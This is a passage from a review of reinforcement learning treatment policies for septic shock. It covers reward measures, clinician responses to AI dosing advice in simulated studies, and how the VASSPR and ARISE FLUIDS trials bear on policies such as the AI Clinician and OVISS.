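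Organ support-free days, which Tan and colleagues used to compare rewards, measure much the same thing on a single scale. One argument for them is that they need not be a surrogate. Weir and Taylor distinguish surrogates from intermediate endpoints, such as the frequency of chest pain, which can matter to patients even if survival does not change. A week less on a ventilator is arguably an intermediate endpoint, but few patients would care about a small fall in SOFA for its own sake.

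Support-free days also reflect treatment effects that mortality may be too insensitive to detect. De Grooth and colleagues note that many deaths depend on old age or severe chronic illness, which intensive care cannot change. Unlike an average SOFA score, the number of support-free days does not improve when the sickest patients die, because death stops the count and, in the usual version, resets it to zero.

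One objection is that scoring deaths as zero lets enough extra days for survivors outweigh additional deaths, as it does with ventilator-free days. Because the measure also includes vasopressors and dialysis, a day on a small dose of norepinephrine counts the same as a day on a ventilator and dialysis together, although most patients would find the second far worse. Units also differ in when they start dialysis and how quickly they reduce vasopressors, so the count partly reflects local practice.

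The objection is more basic for a policy that controls vasopressors. If the policy withholds norepinephrine from a patient with a mean pressure of 50 mm Hg and the patient survives the day without other support, that day counts as free of organ support. The low pressure may damage the patient's kidneys, but a one-week count would miss some of the damage that appears later. Researchers who use the measure for such policies need to report deaths, dialysis and days on each kind of support separately, and to follow patients for longer than the policy treats them.

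## Prospective studies and randomised trials

The surest way to test whether a reward reflects patients' interests is to compare deaths between patients whose care is guided by a policy trained on that reward and patients who receive usual care. As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have done this in sepsis. Researchers have studied how doctors respond to a policy's advice in simulated cases, and other groups have run large trials of treatment changes that learned policies tend to recommend.

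### Many policies, few tests on patients

*Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten et al., 2024) reviewed 36 journal articles and conference papers on learned policies in intensive care. All of them reported that the policy did better than clinicians, but they based this comparison on past records, and none showed that using a learned policy improved patient outcomes.

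Zhao (2026) similarly found that most studies develop policies retrospectively and few test them as interventions. Zhao treats a good retrospective result as an early finding that later studies should build on. Researchers would first test a policy in simulation and on another hospital's records, then run it on live data without showing anyone its recommendations. A few clinicians would then receive its advice before a controlled trial began. Most sepsis policies with published results have got no further than testing on another hospital's records.

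Running a policy silently cannot show a benefit, because treatment does not change. It would, however, quickly reveal whether the policy relies on measurements taken after the decision or on laboratory results that have not yet arrived.

If the AI Clinician's estimated value were right and mortality fell from 16% to 1%, a trial would need only 50 or 60 patients in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. Detecting a fall from 16% to 14%, which is a more realistic hope for a change in drug doses, would take about 5,000 patients in each group.

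One registered trial examines a decision fairly close to the one OVISS studied. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a randomised comparison in which a decision-support tool prompts doctors to start vasopressin according to the norepinephrine dose. The trial's outcomes include whether doctors start the drug within the assigned dose range and how well they adhere to the tool. However, the trial tests a dose threshold, and the description does not indicate that an algorithm learned this threshold from outcomes.

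### How doctors responded to the AI Clinician

A policy that gives advice can affect patients only through the doctors who receive it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) studied how 86 intensive care doctors responded to such advice. Each doctor saw 16 patient cases and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. For some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with an explanation of which measurements had mattered most.

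The AI's suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions considerably. Adding an explanation did not increase the effect, and doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more influenced by them than doctors who did not. So if a badly chosen reward leads to bad advice, some of that advice would probably affect patients' treatment, and a simple explanation may not do much to prevent it.

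*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting. Doctors worked in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a patient chart, an experimenter playing the nurse, and a screen showing the AI's recommendations. They chose doses before seeing each recommendation and could change them afterwards. They rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

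Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors also looked more at unsafe recommendations, but not at the explanation or back at the patient's monitor and chart. They seem to have recognised a strange dose from their own knowledge without investigating where it came from. This would protect patients from a recommendation to withhold vasopressors at a mean arterial pressure of 45 mm Hg, but it would help less with a dose that is slightly too low for thousands of patients, the kind of error that confounding by indication could easily produce.

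These rejection rates would also affect a trial's results. Suppose that 5% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe, and a patient gets one recommendation every four hours for three days. At the simulated rates, doctors would accept about 7 unsafe recommendations per 100 patients. They would also reject more than a quarter of the safe ones, so few patients would get the policy's treatment throughout. Zhao points out that clinicians who accept, change, delay or ignore advice create a joint policy with the algorithm. A trial would measure the effect of that joint policy, whereas off-policy evaluation normally assumes that doctors carry out every recommendation.

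### VASSPR and the timing of vasopressin

OVISS recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors gave it to, and at lower doses of norepinephrine. *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a trial of a shift in the same direction at 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals recommended adding vasopressin either once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or only once it reached 0.4. Each hospital was randomly assigned one of these strategies to start with, then switched every month. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

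This design addresses the main weakness of OVISS, because the recommended threshold depended on the month in which the patient arrived rather than on how ill the patient was. Each hospital also used both strategies, so differences between hospitals should largely cancel out.

The trial, whose results appeared in JAMA, included 3,959 adults with septic shock between February 2024 and July 2025 (Europa Press, *Sepsis*, 2026). Its registry record, reproduced in ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists a planned enrolment of 2,050. The trial ran for the planned 18 months, so the hospitals probably had more eligible patients than the investigators expected.

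Survival, time to leaving hospital and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the two strategies. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes with earlier use of vasopressin. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold. The lead investigator, Ithan Peltan, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock gets worse before adding vasopressin.

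The strength of this evidence against OVISS depends on the trial's precision and on how much treatment actually differed between the strategies. If about 30% of patients died and the groups were of similar size, the 95% interval for the difference in mortality would extend about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate, or somewhat more after allowing for similarities between patients treated at the same hospital in the same month. OVISS implied a fall in mortality from 41% to about 36%, and the same odds ratio would lower a mortality of 30% by about 4 points.

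But many patients in VASSPR would have had similar treatment under both strategies. Patients whose norepinephrine dose never reaches 0.1 get no vasopressin with either threshold, while those whose dose rises past 0.4 get it with both, though sooner with the lower one. The strategies differ most for patients whose dose peaks between the two thresholds. Doctors could also depart from the recommendation. If the month of arrival changed the treatment of 40 patients in every 100, and mortality fell by 4 percentage points among those 40, overall mortality would fall by only 1.6 points, an effect VASSPR could easily miss.

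The trial is much harder to reconcile with the records that Gretchen Sacha's group examined. In those records, the odds of death were nearly twice as high when vasopressin started at 28 µg of norepinephrine a minute as when it started at 9. VASSPR's two thresholds are 32 and 8 µg a minute for an 80 kg patient, so the trial compared almost the same doses. If waiting for the higher dose doubled the odds of death in the 40% of patients whose treatment changed, raising their mortality from 25% to 40%, overall mortality would rise by 6 points, about double the trial's likely margin of error. The difference in the records therefore probably came mostly from how ill the patients were. Rimawi puts overall hospital mortality in those records at 40% to 45%, so many of the patients were very ill.

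VASSPR agrees better with the neutral result that OVISS found for starting vasopressin in everyone at two hours. Kalimouttou's group included that rule only as a negative control, but its result now looks like a reasonable forecast of what happens when hospitals simply start the drug earlier.

The OVISS reward would probably still have favoured the lower threshold, because it adds points when vasopressin replaces some norepinephrine. In VASSPR, any such reduction in norepinephrine did not come with a detectable gain in survival.

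### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, June 2026) compared two strategies that differ in the same way. The trial enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 sites in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and included 963 of them in the main analysis. All had come to an emergency department with a suspected infection, a lactate above 2 mmol/L, and low blood pressure despite at least a litre of fluid.

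In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped using fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once. They could still give 250 mL of fluid at a time for reasons such as rising lactate or very little urine. In the fluids group, doctors gave as much as another litre in the first hour, then 500 mL at a time as needed, and started a vasopressor once they judged the patient had enough fluid. Doctors followed the assigned strategy for 6 to 24 hours.

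Over 24 hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 1,140 mL of fluid, compared with 2,248 mL in the fluids group. Vasopressors were given to 86.5% of the vasopressor group and 67.6% of the fluids group, starting a median of 0.4 and 1.4 hours after randomisation, respectively. Critical Care Reviews' *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (2026), an appraisal of the trial, calls this a strong separation but notes that two thirds of the fluids group still received a vasopressor. Patients in both groups had also already received a median of 1.5 litres of fluid. The trial therefore compared about a litre more or less fluid, and an hour's difference in starting vasopressors, rather than fluid with no fluid.

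The main outcome was the number of days alive and out of hospital over 90 days, counted as zero for anyone who died. The median was 76 in both groups, and the interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 2.7 days. This excludes a difference in medians of seven days, the size the trial was designed to detect.

It is less informative about deaths. By day 28, 62 patients had died in the vasopressor group and 48 in the fluids group (relative risk 1.29, interval 0.91 to 1.85). By day 90, 79 and 69 had died (1.14, 0.85 to 1.54). An intensive care specialist commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objects that the main outcome hides these additional deaths. The objection is partly fair, because a median depends on the patient in the middle of the ranking and would hardly move if two more patients in every hundred died. Another commentator there suggests that early fluid may offer a substantially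 better chance of survival. The intervals are compatible with that, but also with a small benefit from early vasopressors.

Two earlier trials also compared less fluid with more. In CLOVERS (Shapiro, 2023), patients with low blood pressure from sepsis received either restrictive or liberal fluid treatment for 24 hours. In CLASSIC (Meyhoff et al., 2022), patients were already in intensive care with septic shock, and the restriction lasted throughout their stay. The table gives deaths by day 90, but for CLOVERS it includes only deaths before discharge home. The interval for ARISE FLUIDS is a simple calculation from the numbers of deaths.

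| Trial | Patients | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | 42.3% | 42.1% | +0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | 14.0% | 14.9% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 963 | 16.4% | 14.4% | +2.0 (−2.5 to 6.6) |

The precision-weighted average of the three differences is +0.2 points, with an interval of about −2.3 to 2.6. This is only a rough guide, because the trials differ in their patients and in how they restricted fluid. Still, the interval is consistent with a benefit of at most about two lives per 100 patients. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied a benefit of about 16 per 100 in the American validation data, and the later policy of Wu and colleagues implied about 15.

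### Process measures in ARISE FLUIDS

ARISE FLUIDS also shows that some short-term measures of success can be misleading. Among patients who received vasopressors, the median time to stopping them was 22.4 hours in the vasopressor group and 30.1 hours in the fluids group. Among patients admitted to intensive care, the median stay there was 59 hours in the vasopressor group and 69 hours in the fluids group. A reward for stopping vasopressors sooner or shortening the intensive care stay would have favoured the vasopressor strategy, even though that strategy did not increase days out of hospital and may have increased deaths.

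Both gaps could arise without anyone recovering faster. About 18 more patients in every 100 received vasopressors under the vasopressor strategy, and many of them presumably had milder shock that would have responded to fluid. Such patients come off vasopressors quickly, which lowers the median. Similarly, 76.5% of the vasopressor group went to intensive care, compared with 67.8% of the fluids group, and the additional patients probably needed only a short stay. Peake and colleagues warn that the assigned treatment affected these measures and do not count them as evidence of benefit.

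Across all patients, the early-vasopressor group had slightly fewer days free of vasopressors over 28 days (a difference of −0.2 days, −0.5 to −0.1). Early vasopressors therefore looked better on time to stopping the drug but worse on days without it, because time to stopping leaves out everyone who never needed the drug.

SOFA would probably have counted against early vasopressors in the first hours. Starting norepinephrine can add two points, so treating 19 more patients in every 100 adds nearly 0.4 points to the group's average. With vasopressin in VASSPR, SOFA would probably have favoured the earlier treatment. A policy trained on SOFA could therefore have learned a preference in both cases, although earlier treatment did not detectably change survival in either trial. Lactate may have been a better guide here, because Peake and colleagues found that laboratory and physiological measurements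 changed in similar ways in both groups, and the main outcome was also similar.

The clearest difference in harm was pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which doctors reported in 0.6% of the vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group. The doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, so they may have looked harder for oedema after giving more fluid. Ventilator use was also almost the same in the two groups (15.4% and 15.1%). If the difference in oedema is real, it is a reason to prefer less fluid that a reward based on survival would not reflect.

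### What a fixed strategy can show about an individual rule

None of these trials tested a learned policy. VASSPR recommended one threshold to every doctor in a hospital for a month, while the OVISS policy updates its recommendation for each patient every hour. A trial can also find no average effect because benefit in some patients cancels out harm in others. If early vasopressin prevented 5 deaths per 100 in half of all patients and caused 5 per 100 in the other half, a trial of early against late treatment would find no difference. A rule that gave it early only to the patients it helps would save 2.5 lives per 100 compared with either strategy.

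This defence works best for a rule that divides patients fairly evenly, but the OVISS policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients. If a trial gave early vasopressin to everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and mortality was exactly equal, the policy could save 5 lives per 100 patients overall only if early vasopressin raised mortality by about 38 percentage points in the 13% for whom the policy advises against it. A harm that large would be hard to overlook in practice. VASSPR was a less clean comparison than this hypothetical trial, so it leaves more room for a benefit, but when a rule recommends the drug for nearly everyone, little of its benefit can come from selecting patients.

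Similar reasoning applies to fluids. In ARISE FLUIDS, about 15% of patients died under each strategy. A perfect rule for choosing between the two could save them all only if every patient who died in the fluids group would have lived with early vasopressors, and every patient who died in the vasopressor group would have lived with fluids. Almost every death from septic shock would then be the result of a wrong decision about roughly a litre of fluid and an hour's delay in starting vasopressors. The AI Clinician had more options and up to three days to use them, but its estimated value could still be accurate only if something close to this were true.

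A gain of one or two lives per 100 is much more plausible, and the trials don't exclude it. Subgroup results do little to identify the patients who might benefit. In ARISE FLUIDS, early vasopressors were associated with 1.1 more days alive and out of hospital when lactate was below 3 mmol/L and 2.0 fewer when it was higher, but both intervals include zero. Critical Care Reviews finds no credible group of responders. A learned policy combines many measurements, so it might identify patients whom a split by lactate alone would miss. It could also fit noise, since an algorithm can form far more subgroups than a trial's investigators would test.

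Before starting a new trial, researchers could use the data from these trials to check learned policies. For each patient in ARISE FLUIDS, they could work out from the measurements at randomisation whether a policy would have favoured more fluid or an early vasopressor. About half of the patients will have been randomly assigned to the treatment that the policy favoured. These patients should be about as ill as the rest, unlike patients whose doctors happened to agree with a policy, so lower mortality among them would be evidence for the policy. With 960 patients, the estimated difference in mortality would have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to test a claim that a policy would prevent 15 deaths per 100 patients, but not a claim that it would prevent two. The comparison would test only the policy's first decision, and the trial would need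 to have recorded the measurements that the policy uses.

A new trial would need about 10,000 patients to detect a gain of two lives per 100 patients. VASSPR suggests that this is feasible, since its 13 hospitals enrolled about 220 patients a month as part of routine care. At that rate, they would need almost four years, and a larger network would need less time. Europa Press reports that Intermountain Health is already using the same system to start further trials.
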